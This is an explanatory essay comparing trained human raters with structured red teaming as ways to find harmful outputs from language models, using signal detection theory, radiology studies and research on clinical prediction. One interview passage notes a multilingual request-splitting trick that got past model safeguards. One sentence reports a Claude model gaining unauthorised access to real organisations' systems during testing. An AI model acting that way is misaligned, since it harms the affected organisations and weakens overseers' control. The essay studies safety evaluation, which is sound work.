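# Expert judgement and structured red teaming in finding harmful AI outputs, familiar and unfamiliar

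## Two tasks in finding a harmful output

A harmful output is text, code or an action from an AI model that could injure someone or help a person cause injury, such as working instructions for making a poison or a reply that encourages a person in crisis to hurt themselves. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, look for such outputs before and after they release a model. They rely on two methods. In expert judgement, a rater with professional or policy training reads outputs and decides which are harmful, often within seconds. In structured red teaming, people or programs attack the model according to a plan that sets the risks to cover, the instructions and the scoring in advance.

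Finding a harmful output involves two tasks. Expert judgement is built mainly for one and structured red teaming for the other, though people often compare the two methods as if they did the same job.

### Red teaming and its kinds

By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for the side that played the Soviet Union in its modelling (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). Computer security later adopted the term for simulated attacks. In AI, red teaming means probing a model to make it produce harmful or unwanted outputs. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues object that this wording leaves open which behaviours count, who should take part and how testers should report what they find. Usage has since narrowed in one respect.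 At the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that most people used "AI red teaming" to mean only testing a model by sending it prompts.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) distinguishes manual, automated and mixed methods of red teaming. Most of the published work is now automated. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 were manual.

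Red teaming exercises also differ in how much the organisers decide in advance. In open-ended red teaming, the testers choose what to look for. In one well-known exercise in the 2026 review, the organisers told people little more than to "make the AI behave badly". In structured red teaming, the instructions name a single risk area and list its subcategories. This difference is separate from whether a person or a program does the testing, since either can follow a fixed plan or search freely.

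Red teaming also varies in purpose. Some of OpenAI's campaigns target known policy violations, while others explore areas that no policy clearly covers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish red teaming that produces a number, such as the share of attacks that succeed, from red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", where one bad output shows that the failure is possible and there is no need to measure how often it happens.

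### Elicitation and recognition

A test programme finds a harmful output only if the model produces it during testing and somebody, or some program, then recognises it as harmful. Getting a model to show a behaviour it is capable of is called elicitation. In symbols:

P(found) = P(elicited) × P(recognised, given elicited)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is capable of 100 dangerous behaviours. A structured programme runs enough planned attacks to elicit 90 of them, but its scoring rules flag only 30% of those, so it finds 90 × 0.3 = 27 behaviours. A group of experts working without a plan has time to elicit only 40 but recognises 70% of them, so it finds 40 × 0.7 = 28. If the experts reviewed the structured programme's outputs and still recognised 70%, they would find 90 × 0.7 = 63.

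| Invented example, 100 dangerous behaviours | Found | Elicited but not recognised | Never elicited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured programme, scored by its own rules | 27 | 63 | 10 |
| Experts working unaided | 28 | 12 | 60 |
| Structured programme, outputs reviewed by experts | 63 | 27 | 10 |

The first two rows have almost the same total, but the structured programme would gain more from better recognition and the unaided experts from better elicitation. Raising recognition by 10 percentage points would give the structured programme 9 more findings, while raising elicitation by 10 points would give it only 3. For the unaided experts, the same improvements would add 4 and 7 findings. A comparison that reports only the number of harms found cannot show which step limits a method.

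The 63 in the last row assumes that recognition stays at 70%, which may well be wrong. Experts tend to probe for what they know, so they are likely to recognise the outputs they elicit. A planned programme may elicit stranger outputs, and far more of them, and either change could push recognition below 70%. The second factor in the formula is a conditional probability that depends on the set of outputs as much as on the rater.

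Practitioners' accounts show the same division. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. Twenty described the work as searching an enormous space of possible prompts, and judged it by attack success and coverage (how much of the range of possible failures the tests probe). The other two described it as detecting bad content, and judged it against labelled examples. All 22 had a computer science background and most were doctoral students, so the proportions may not hold inside companies.

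Real tests also sometimes elicit harmful outputs without anyone recognising them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a review of old test transcripts found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

### Who does each task

Red teams inside the companies, outside specialists, members of the public and other AI models all do elicitation. OpenAI describes internal and external testing of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, with jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards), and new rounds of attack by automated red-teaming models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests with single prompts, longer conversations and tasks the model carries out as an agent, using software tools. Another Anthropic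 safety report lists external red teaming, a bug bounty (which pays outsiders for flaws they report) and informal reports from pilot use. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes its attacks from public competitions.

Recognition is spread just as widely. At DEF CON in 2024 the contestants did the eliciting, and a team of judges worked through the weekend to assess every submitted report by hand. For tests of misuse in hacking, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, advise letting the model build something as a coding agent and then asking cyber experts whether the product is dangerous. (They write for Scale AI, which sells such testing.)

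Specialists matter because some harms are hard to see without training. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that machines cannot reliably judge instructions for making poison gas, and that professionals have to check whether the instructions are accurate. Yet none of the 22 practitioners had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) similarly warns, in its discussion of red teaming, that annotators without the relevant background may rate technical content on nuclear reactors or software exploits without having a settled judgement about it.

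However, red teaming can produce more conversations than people can read. Gray Swan counts 8.5 million, and reading them all once, at half a minute each, would take about 71,000 hours, or some 35 working years. Developers therefore leave most of the scoring to automated judges, models that score other models' outputs for harm, and use people for samples, disputes and specialist subjects. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic recommends checking such judges against human experts.

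In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would work with access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Transluce, will examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations for what they miss.

### Hit rates, false alarms and rare harms

A rater who flags everything never misses a harmful output, so measuring recognition requires two numbers: the hit rate, which is the share of harmful outputs flagged, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless outputs flagged. Machine-learning papers use the same quantities under other names. For example, *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for automated safety judges, reports recall on unsafe responses and the false-positive rate on safe ones.

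Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, combines the two into a measure of discrimination called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations. The formula comes from a model in which each output appears harmful to the rater to some degree, the degrees for harmless and harmful outputs form two bell curves of equal width, and the rater flags every output above some threshold. The value d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A rater with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68. A rater who guesses has a d′ of zero.

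Moving the threshold changes the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but not d′. With d′ still at 1.68, a rater who flags more readily could catch 95% of harmful outputs but would also flag about 48% of harmless ones. A rater who flags less readily could cut false alarms to about 5% but would catch only half of the harmful outputs. A new policy or a sterner briefing may therefore change how much raters flag without making them better at telling harmful from harmless. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models.

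Rarity does more damage than most people expect. Take 10,000 outputs of which 100 are dangerous, and a rater with 80% hits and 20% false alarms. The rater flags 80 of the 100 dangerous outputs and also 1,980 of the 9,900 harmless ones. That makes 2,060 flags, of which 80, or just under 4%, are correct. The general rule, which Chouldechova and colleagues set out for automated judges, is

share flagged = (hit rate × α) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − α))

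where α is the true share of harmful outputs. In this case it gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.206. Anyone who took the flags at face value would report that 20.6% of outputs were dangerous when the truth was 1%.

Judge errors can also distort comparisons between models, as the same formula shows. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems, with half of all attacks succeeding against each, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge makes different kinds of error on each system, so one looks safer, with an expected measured success rate of 46% against 60% for the other.

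Low false-alarm rates therefore matter a great deal in ordinary traffic. Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations for harm, and Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that one model flags 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a heavier classifier identifies, with 1% false positives. At those rates, 78 of the 177 flags raised on the 10,000 outputs above would be correct. However, the 78% measures agreement with the heavier classifier, so it does not account for harms that both miss.

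Elicitation can make a rater's flags more reliable without making the rater more skilled. If a red team's attacks raise the dangerous share of outputs from 1% to 50%, the rater who catches 80% of dangerous outputs and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones is right in four flags out of five. Raters who look accurate on red-team transcripts may therefore raise mostly false alarms on everyday conversations, where dangerous outputs are rarer.

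### Agreement between raters

Researchers need to know the right answer to calculate a hit rate, and for many outputs nobody knows it. In those cases they measure inter-rater reliability instead, which is how much raters agree on an output's score beyond what chance would produce. They commonly use one of three statistics for this.

Kappa measures agreement on categories such as "harmful" and "harmless", and its basic form compares two raters. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two raters each flag 10% of outputs and agree on 91% of all outputs, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.5.

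Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scores that are categories, ranks or quantities. On a severity scale, it can give more weight to a disagreement between 1 and 5 than to one between 4 and 5.

For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates what share of the variation comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from differences between raters and random error. The ICC is normally higher for the average of several raters than for a single rater, so a reported value is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which was used.

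None of the three is a measure of correctness. In the study of system prompts, three differently worded versions of one automated judge agreed with a mean kappa of .747, but the paper cautions that they may share systematic errors. People who attended the same training can also share errors.

### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

An unfamiliar harm falls outside both the rater's training and the test plan's categories. In practice, people use "unfamiliar" more loosely, for three situations that make elicitation and recognition difficult in different ways.

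The mildest kind of unfamiliarity is a new instance of a known harm that looks unlike earlier cases. A practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues described splitting a request into phrases, each in a different language, which got past safeguards that held in any single language. Eliciting the output is harder here than recognising it, because a rater who knows the harm has a fair chance of spotting it once the model has answered in plain words.

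Both steps can fail on a new category of harm, because the plan contains no attacks aimed at it and the rubric, the written scale that tells raters what each score means, has no entry for it. Two of the interviewed practitioners had dealt with this differently. One fixed 22 categories before testing began, while the other read what users had tried on a chatbot and then sorted it into six types. According to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, preset categories can miss unexpected harms, and categories drawn up afterwards depend on the judgement of whoever does the sorting.

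Some harms are visible only across many outputs or over time. For example, a hiring assistant might mark down applicants with certain surnames by a few points. Each assessment would be defensible, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared thousands of them. Even better raters would miss it if they saw one output at a time. Long conversations pose a smaller version of this problem. A model may answer the first question properly but give harmful information after the user has gradually changed the context, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Yet 19 of the 22 practitioners worked only with single exchanges.

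Which method people trust more depends largely on which step they think is weaker. Advocates of trained raters argue that the ability to recognise harmful outputs is scarce, and that experience lets people see harms no rubric lists. Advocates of structured red teaming answer that nobody can recognise an output the model never produced in testing, and that only a plan shows what remains untested. A third position, the conditional view, draws on the psychology of expertise and holds that fast recognition is reliable where cases follow stable patterns and the expert has learned from quick feedback. Elsewhere it is unreliable, however confident the expert feels.

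## The case for trained raters

The central argument for trained raters is that they may notice harms that no rubric describes. A rubric covers the harms its writers foresaw and could put into words, but someone who has read thousands of model outputs has learned what ordinary ones look like and may notice when one is different. This argument is about recognising harmful outputs, not eliciting them. If it is right, leaving trained raters out of a test programme would most reduce its ability to catch harms nobody planned for.

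The case for trained raters draws on a detailed theory of how experts make decisions and on careful measurements of radiologists. There is little direct evidence about people who review AI outputs, so the case depends largely on how well those findings apply to them.

### How recognition leads to a decision

Gary Klein, an American psychologist, developed the recognition-primed decision model to explain how people such as fireground commanders make good decisions under time pressure and with incomplete information. The experts in his book *Sources of Power* (1998) rarely set out several options and compare them. According to the model, they decide in these steps:

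1. The expert picks up cues, the few features of a situation that experience has shown to matter.
2. The cues match a type of situation that the expert already knows, usually without any deliberate search.
3. The known type brings expectations about what should happen next.
4. It also brings a typical action to mind, which the expert considers alone and does not compare with alternatives.
5. The expert imagines carrying the action out. If it seems likely to fail, the expert adjusts it or moves on to another, and settles on the first that looks workable.

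Some decisions skip steps. People act almost at once in a familiar situation, but in an unclear one they spend most of their effort working out what kind of situation it is. Raters can take only a few actions, such as passing an output, flagging it or sending it to a specialist, so most of their work is in the first three steps.

An expert can notice a problem before being able to name it, because the situation doesn't match what they expected. In Klein's best-known case, a fire lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a small kitchen fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. He felt uneasy and ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong. Shortly afterwards the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement he had not known about.

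A rater might have a similar experience with text. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to clear a blocked drain, and the reply gives exact quantities, a reaction temperature and advice on keeping the smell from the neighbours. An experienced rater might notice that household advice does not normally read like this and, without knowing which substance the instructions would produce, send the reply to a chemist who does.

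Klein gathered such cases largely by interviewing experts after the event, which helps explain how they think but is a poor measure of how often they are right. People are more likely to remember feeling uneasy if the floor then collapsed than if nothing happened. The model also predicts failures, since an expert who matches a situation to the wrong type will form the wrong expectations. Whether a job teaches sound expectations depends on stable patterns and quick feedback.

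### What radiologists see at a glance

Radiology offers much better measurements, because a biopsy or a later scan can show who was right. In a "flash" experiment, researchers show a medical image for a fraction of a second, too briefly for a deliberate search, and then ask whether it was abnormal. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues, 2022) describes an early study by Kundel and Nodine in which radiologists who saw chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds noticed about 70% of the abnormalities, with a d′ of 1. Karla Evans and colleagues later found a similar ability with mammograms. The radiologists' average d′ in that work was about 0.7 after 250 milliseconds and about 1 after two seconds, according to *Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018). Novices who saw the same images did no better than chance.

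A d′ of 1 is well above guessing but far from enough for a diagnosis. With a neutral threshold, it means catching 69% of abnormal images and wrongly flagging 31% of normal ones. Radiologists do much better when they can search an image freely. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) cites a d′ of 2.5 for chest X-rays and 1.9 for mammograms under those conditions.

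The skill also appears to be specific to what the radiologists have learned. Bilalić and colleagues compared 16 radiologists, who each had more than five years' experience and had seen over 10,000 X-rays, with 18 final-year medical students. Both groups saw chest X-rays for 200 or 500 milliseconds. Some were upside down, which keeps every detail but breaks the familiar arrangement. At 200 milliseconds, the students did no better than guessing on either upright or inverted images. The radiologists did significantly better on upright images than on inverted ones, and the longer exposure improved their performance only on the upright images.

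In a second experiment, the researchers marked a small patch of each X-ray in advance and asked whether it contained a nodule. The radiologists again beat the students, but turning the image over no longer made a difference. The first impression seems to rely on a learned arrangement of the whole image, while judging a single detail seems to draw on something else. Studies that Bilalić and colleagues review found that radiologists were no better than untrained people at similar tasks outside their specialty, with everyday scenes and objects.

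Novices can learn a basic version of the skill without years of training. DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, gave 20 undergraduates a short computer course in classifying images of skin tissue. The program corrected each answer, highlighted any diseased area and kept showing a category until the student had identified it correctly and quickly three times in a row. The students then saw 288 images, half of them abnormal, for half a second each. They detected and classified the abnormalities better than chance, though memory may explain part of the result because some of the test images had appeared in the training. Parts of this ability also depended on how quickly the students had learned to recognise normal tissue. If raters of AI outputs learn in the same way, their training should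 include plenty of harmless outputs as well as harmful ones.

### Sensing an abnormality without finding it

Radiologists can reportedly sense that something is wrong even when the image contains nothing for them to point to. In one of Evans and colleagues' experiments, which Carrigan and colleagues describe, some of the mammograms showed only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. Radiologists who saw these images for half a second distinguished them from normal cases with a d′ of 0.59.

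Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, extended the claim to cancers that had not yet appeared. Twenty-three breast radiologists and breast physicians viewed 200 mammograms for half a second each and rated how abnormal each one seemed from 0 to 100. Forty of the mammograms had no visible sign of cancer but came from women who later developed breast cancer. Another 40 came from women who were still free of cancer two years later. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal case higher than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

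The median AUC was 0.81 for mammograms with a current cancer and 0.555 for those taken before any visible sign. Twenty of the 23 readers scored above 0.5 on these early images, and the best reached 0.67. The average effect was therefore real but very small. A typical reader shown one early image and one normal image would give the early one the higher rating about 11 times in 20, compared with 10 by chance.

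The readers who did best on the early images also tended to do best on the visible cancers, which suggests a general skill that varies between people. Breast density did not explain the results, because it was similar across the groups of images. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression*, by several of the same researchers, reports that a computer can predict such impressions from features of the whole image, so the readers seem to be responding to something measurable.

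Brennan and colleagues also cite some evidence from ordinary practice, in studies of women whom radiologists called back because something felt wrong, even though the radiologists could not locate any cancer. Over the next three to ten years, these women were 1.4 to 6.6 times as likely to develop aggressive and larger cancers as women who were not called back.

The table puts these results on one scale. The last column assumes a neutral threshold, and the d′ for the early images is converted from the AUC of 0.555.

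| What the radiologists judged | Viewing time | d′ | Hit rate / false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Unlimited | 2.5 | 89% / 11% |
| Mammograms, some with cancer | Unlimited | 1.9 | 83% / 17% |
| Mammograms of one breast, some with an abnormality | 0.5 seconds | 1.16 | 72% / 28% |
| Chest X-rays | 0.2 seconds | 1.0 | 69% / 31% |
| Healthy breast, cancer in the other | 0.5 seconds | 0.59 | 62% / 38% |
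| Mammograms before any visible sign of cancer | 0.5 seconds | about 0.2 | 54% / 46% |

Researchers disagree about what explains this ability. Kundel and Nodine held that an expert compares the image with a stored picture of normal anatomy, and that a mismatch directs the eyes to the right place. On that view, an expert who senses an abnormality should have some idea where it is. Evans and colleagues argued that the first impression comes from statistics of the whole image and carries no information about location. When they asked radiologists to click on the abnormality after a half-second view, the clicks were no more accurate than chance, though the same radiologists had detected abnormalities well above chance.

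Carrigan and colleagues questioned that result on several grounds. A click just outside a lesion counts as a miss, although it shows that the reader knew roughly where to look. Some correct detections are lucky guesses, so the clicks that go with them are random. And failing to find evidence of location knowledge doesn't show that there is none. The team tested 12 experienced readers on 160 mammograms, half of which contained a single mass, with exposures of a quarter of a second and a full second. Many of the clicks that seemed wrong contained rough information about location.

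For visible masses, this weakens the claim that detection and location are separate. It does not explain the results from healthy breasts and early mammograms, where there was no mass to locate. If a rater's unease about an AI output usually comes with a rough location, a test programme should get useful answers by asking "which part bothered you?" But if the unease sometimes comes from the whole output, a form that requires raters to highlight an offending passage would discard some true alarms.

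Looking longer does not by itself strengthen the impression. Raat and colleagues showed mammograms to 16 radiologists for half a second. They let a separate group of 11 look for as long as they liked, but told them to give their gut feeling and not to search. The groups performed about equally well. The comparison is rough because the groups saw somewhat different sets of images in different years. Together with the free-viewing figures, though, it suggests that the large gain comes from searching the image.

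### How much to trust one person's impression

A group of readers can do better than chance on average even if each reader is unreliable on any given case. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*. Thirty-nine readers rated the same 160 mammograms twice, about seven weeks apart, after seeing each for half a second. Forty of the images were from women with cancer, 80 were from women who developed it later, and 40 were normal. The cancers were hard cases, since one of the two radiologists who originally read each mammogram had missed the cancer.

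The readers agreed poorly with one another, with an ICC of 0.31 for a single reader's rating. They were not very consistent with themselves either, with a median ICC of 0.52 between a reader's first and second ratings. Only 13 of the 39 readers reached 0.6, which the paper treats as the minimum standard for research. The highest value was 0.756, below the usual mark of 0.9 for excellent reliability.

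Yet their overall accuracy barely changed. The average AUC for telling cancers from normal images was 0.73 in the first round and 0.72 in the second. Readers detected the signal about as often in each round, but in different cases. Averaging all 39 readers' ratings for each image largely cancelled out the noise, and the averages from the two rounds matched almost exactly (ICC 0.96).

A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, shows how quickly averaging helps. If one rater has reliability r and the raters' errors are independent, the average of k raters has reliability

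k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.31, the average of five raters has a reliability of about 0.69, and the average of ten about 0.82. A team that wants to use first impressions therefore needs several people to rate the same output without talking to each other. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the raters share, so a reliable average may still be wrong.

High abnormality ratings were also more informative than low ones. Among the 20 images that a reader rated most abnormal, 11 on average showed cancer and two were normal, where random choice would have given five of each. Among the 20 rated least abnormal, five showed cancer and four were normal, so a low rating was no sign that an image was safe. If people who review AI outputs behave in the same way, their alarm is a good reason to investigate, but their lack of alarm should not be enough to approve a model. A larger share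 of alarms would be false in everyday use, because three-quarters of the images in this experiment came from women who had cancer or would develop it.

Job experience was a poor guide to who had the skill. Individual AUCs for spotting cancers ranged from 0.47, slightly below guessing, to 0.87, and readers who did well in one round tended to do well in the other. But years spent reading mammograms did not predict performance. Weekly caseload and the number of biopsies performed predicted it weakly, though these were two significant results among 39 correlations, about as many as chance would produce. Gandomkar and colleagues also note that in their earlier work, the readers with the best first impressions were not necessarily the best at ordinary diagnosis. A company choosing raters would do better to test them on known cases than to go by their years in the job.

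### From images to text

Social media moderators do the work that most resembles rating AI outputs. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) studied 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, none of them new hires, who each judged 2,400 short posts for hate speech. They took 18 seconds a post on average. When they saw only the post, the fastest moderator averaged under 7 seconds and the slowest 45.

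Some details of the study fit the recognition model. In one condition, seeing the rule that a post was supposed to break did not make the moderators faster. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had looked at the rule only when in doubt, and another 12% said they had ignored it. This is what one would expect from people who recognise most cases and consult the written policy for the rest. Highlighting the relevant words in the post made them 1.34 seconds faster. The moderators said that slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context made them unsure in their normal work, all of which leave a reader without familiar cues.

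The moderators' accuracy is harder to interpret. It ranged from 73% to 92% when measured against the labels in an existing dataset, but 90% of the posts broke the policy, so a moderator who flagged every post would have scored 90%. The labels also came from crowdworkers, whereas platforms normally treat moderators' own decisions as correct. The accuracy figures therefore do not show how well the moderators told harmful posts from harmless ones. The study is informative about their speed, which it was designed to measure.

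Speed does not indicate expertise, though. In *BiasX* (2023), crowdworkers acting as moderators had median times of roughly 11 to 15 seconds per post. The posts and instructions differed from Snapchat's, but people without professional training were not obviously slower.

A larger experiment on decision times also used untrained people. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, recruited 1,854 American adults through an online survey panel and did not select them for moderation experience. Each saw 15 pairs of artificial social media posts alongside a hate speech policy and chose the post more likely to break it. The median decision took 11.4 seconds. People took 31% longer when both posts used the same slur than when the slurs differed. They took 69% longer when neither post had a slur than when one post had a racist slur and the other had none.

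People therefore decide quickly when one striking cue separates the options and slow down when they have to weigh the context. This fits the idea that cues drive fast judgements, but the cue here was a single offensive word, which a keyword filter could find. Many dangerous AI outputs contain no such word. Instructions for making a poison can be polite and well organised, and a reply that encourages a delusion may sound warm. Davidson designed the task to have no correct answers, so we cannot tell from it whether the quick decisions were better or worse than the slow ones.

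Long exposure to harmful material may also have drawbacks. People tend to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* tested this on working moderators and found that reminders to think about accuracy protected them. The experiment covered belief in false claims, not ratings of harm, but it is relevant because the familiarity that lets raters recognise harmful material quickly can also make a false statement feel right.

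### What the evidence leaves open

Extending the case from radiology to AI outputs is an inference that no study has tested directly. In its favour, Bilalić and colleagues argue that experts in chess and tennis use the same basic process as radiologists, making an initial guess from learned patterns and refining it as they look further. If the process is that general, it could work for text too.

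However, an expert sees a chess position, a tennis serve or an X-ray more or less at once, whereas a reader takes in text word by word. At about 250 words a minute, a 500-word reply takes two minutes to read, so a judgement within seconds can cover only a short output or the opening of a long one. The harm may also depend on facts that are not in the text, such as whether the steps of a synthesis would work or whether the person asking is 14 years old, while an X-ray contains at least some of the evidence for the disease. Radiologists can also overlook objects, even large ones, that they do not expect to find in a scan.

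AI red teamers have also had much less time to develop this kind of skill. The 12 readers in the study by Carrigan and colleagues averaged 22 years' experience. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, of whom six had worked on red teaming for about two years and seven for about one. The models they test change within months, so some of what they learn about ordinary outputs goes out of date.

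Research on red teamers has so far consisted mostly of interviews. *Organization Matters* (2025), for instance, asked them about their strategies, the content they test for, their emotional reactions and the support their employers give them. Such interviews can show how people experience the work but not how many harmful outputs they miss. There are also anecdotes, such as that of some testers who felt uneasy about an April 2025 update to GPT-4o before OpenAI released it.

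A direct test would copy the radiology experiments. Trained raters and untrained people would judge the same set of model outputs, first after a short look and then with unlimited time, and the researchers would calculate d′ for each group. The raters would judge the set again some weeks later, to show whether their judgements were consistent. Some of the harmful outputs would have to be of kinds the raters' training had not covered. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, so the hit rate and false-alarm rate of trained raters' first impressions of AI outputs are unknown. The hardest part would be establishing which outputs were harmful without relying on other raters' opinions, because AI outputs have no independent test comparable to a biopsy.

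## The case for structured red teaming

A trained rater can judge only the outputs that testing produces. Supporters of structured red teaming argue that people who test without a plan produce a narrow set of outputs, and that nobody can say afterwards what is missing. They also favour fixed scoring rules, since an expert often judges the same case differently on different days. The evidence on scoring is old and extensive but comes from other fields, and there is much less evidence on eliciting harmful outputs, all of it recent.

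### What goes wrong without a plan

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes the usual exercise in four steps. The organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to bring out undesirable behaviour, and use the results to fix problems and test later models. These steps don't determine where testers look. According to *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), testers who choose where to look tend to drift towards failures they already know or can trigger easily. Organisers make this worse if they reward harms that are easy to identify, or if they recruit testers with similar backgrounds. Hiring more testers is expensive and may not help, because they may attack the same weak spots.

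Neglecting an area matters because a model that can produce a harmful output usually doesn't do so every time. If each attempt has an independent chance p of producing the harm, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that p is 5% and a team makes 1,000 attempts across 20 areas of risk. A plan that divides the attempts equally gives each area 50, enough for a 92% chance of finding the harm. If testers without a plan make only two attempts in that area, the chance is about 10%. The unplanned team may still report more harmful outputs in total, since it spends its time where the model fails most easily, but it will learn less about the other areas.

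The same formula shows why results from different exercises are hard to compare. Against this model, a team that tries each request once will report that 5% of requests succeed, while a team that tries each one ten times and counts a success if any attempt works will report 40%. Both figures are correct, but a developer who wants to know whether a new model is safer than the old one has to keep the number of attempts, the instructions and the scoring the same.

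A plan also makes a test that finds no failures more informative. If n independent attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n (the "rule of three", an approximate 95% upper limit). After 300 clean attempts, the limit is 1%. After three, it is 63% by the exact calculation, so a tester who tried an area briefly and moved on has learned almost nothing about it. The limit applies only to attempts of the same kind, so a more skilful attacker could still succeed often.

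### Fixed rules and expert impressions

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the best-known argument for fixed scoring rules in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). An expert can weigh the evidence about a person in their head, which Meehl called the clinical method, or a fixed rule can turn that evidence into a prediction, always giving the same answer for the same evidence. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two methods on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The rules matched or beat the experts in nearly all of them.

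Later reviews mostly supported his view. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. The rules were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were in eight, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 65. On average the rules were about 10% more accurate, and more experienced experts did not close the gap. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found an advantage of similar size in a meta-analysis of mental health judgements. In hiring, Kuncel and colleagues (2013) found that combining evidence about applicants by formula improved predictions of job performance by more than 50%.

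Much of the advantage comes from consistency. The radiologists who rated the same mammograms twice often gave an image quite different scores. A rule always gives the same image the same score, and it cannot give a detail extra weight because the detail is vivid or because a similar case came up last week.

Meehl's argument concerns how to combine evidence, not how to gather it, so a test programme would still need experts to make observations that no rule could make alone. For example, it could ask a chemist whether a model's answer gives correct quantities, whether a beginner could follow it and how many people the product could injure. A fixed rule would then turn the three answers into a severity score.

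These results may apply less well to AI outputs, because developers get less feedback. Researchers can compare a parole rule's predictions with what the prisoners later did, and adjust its weights if it predicts badly. Developers seldom learn whether a harmful output injured anyone, so they usually write rubrics without this kind of correction, and a rubric with the wrong criteria will keep making the same errors.

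Meehl himself illustrated the other problem with a formula that predicts, correctly in most weeks, that a certain professor will go to the cinema. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because a broken leg is rare but decisive and the formula doesn't account for it. An unfamiliar harm has the same features. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) replied that experts who are free to override a rule treat far too many cases as exceptions, and so lose more accuracy than they gain. That reply is persuasive for routine cases, where exceptions are few, but weaker if the purpose of testing is to find them.

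### How STAR works

STAR, which Weidinger and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, is among the most fully described attempts to plan human red teaming. The model they tested dates from January 2024 and is long out of date, but the method is still a useful example. The researchers recruited 313 people in the United States, of whom 225 attacked the model and 286 judged the results. Many did both, but never on the same dialogue. The testers produced 8,360 dialogues, averaging about 16 turns each. They were paid by time, so nobody had a reason to rush.

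A program wrote the instructions for each dialogue by filling in a template with random values for up to five parameters:

- the rule that the tester should try to make the model break, taken from a content safety policy
- how adversarial the tester should be (low, medium or high)
- the use to imitate, such as searching for information or looking for entertainment
- a topic, which the tester chose freely but had to settle on before starting
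- for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target.

One tester, for example, had to get the model to help with something that could cause direct physical harm, use any trick or threat they could think of, and pretend to be looking for an explanation. The plan set the area to search and left the method to the tester. Weidinger and colleagues limited the plan to five parameters because people can keep only so many instructions in mind.

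Two annotators then judged whether the model had broken the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not", and each wrote their reasons. Doctors and other medical professionals judged the medical dialogues, and professional fact-checkers judged those on matters of public interest. If a dialogue targeted a demographic group, the annotators normally belonged to that group.

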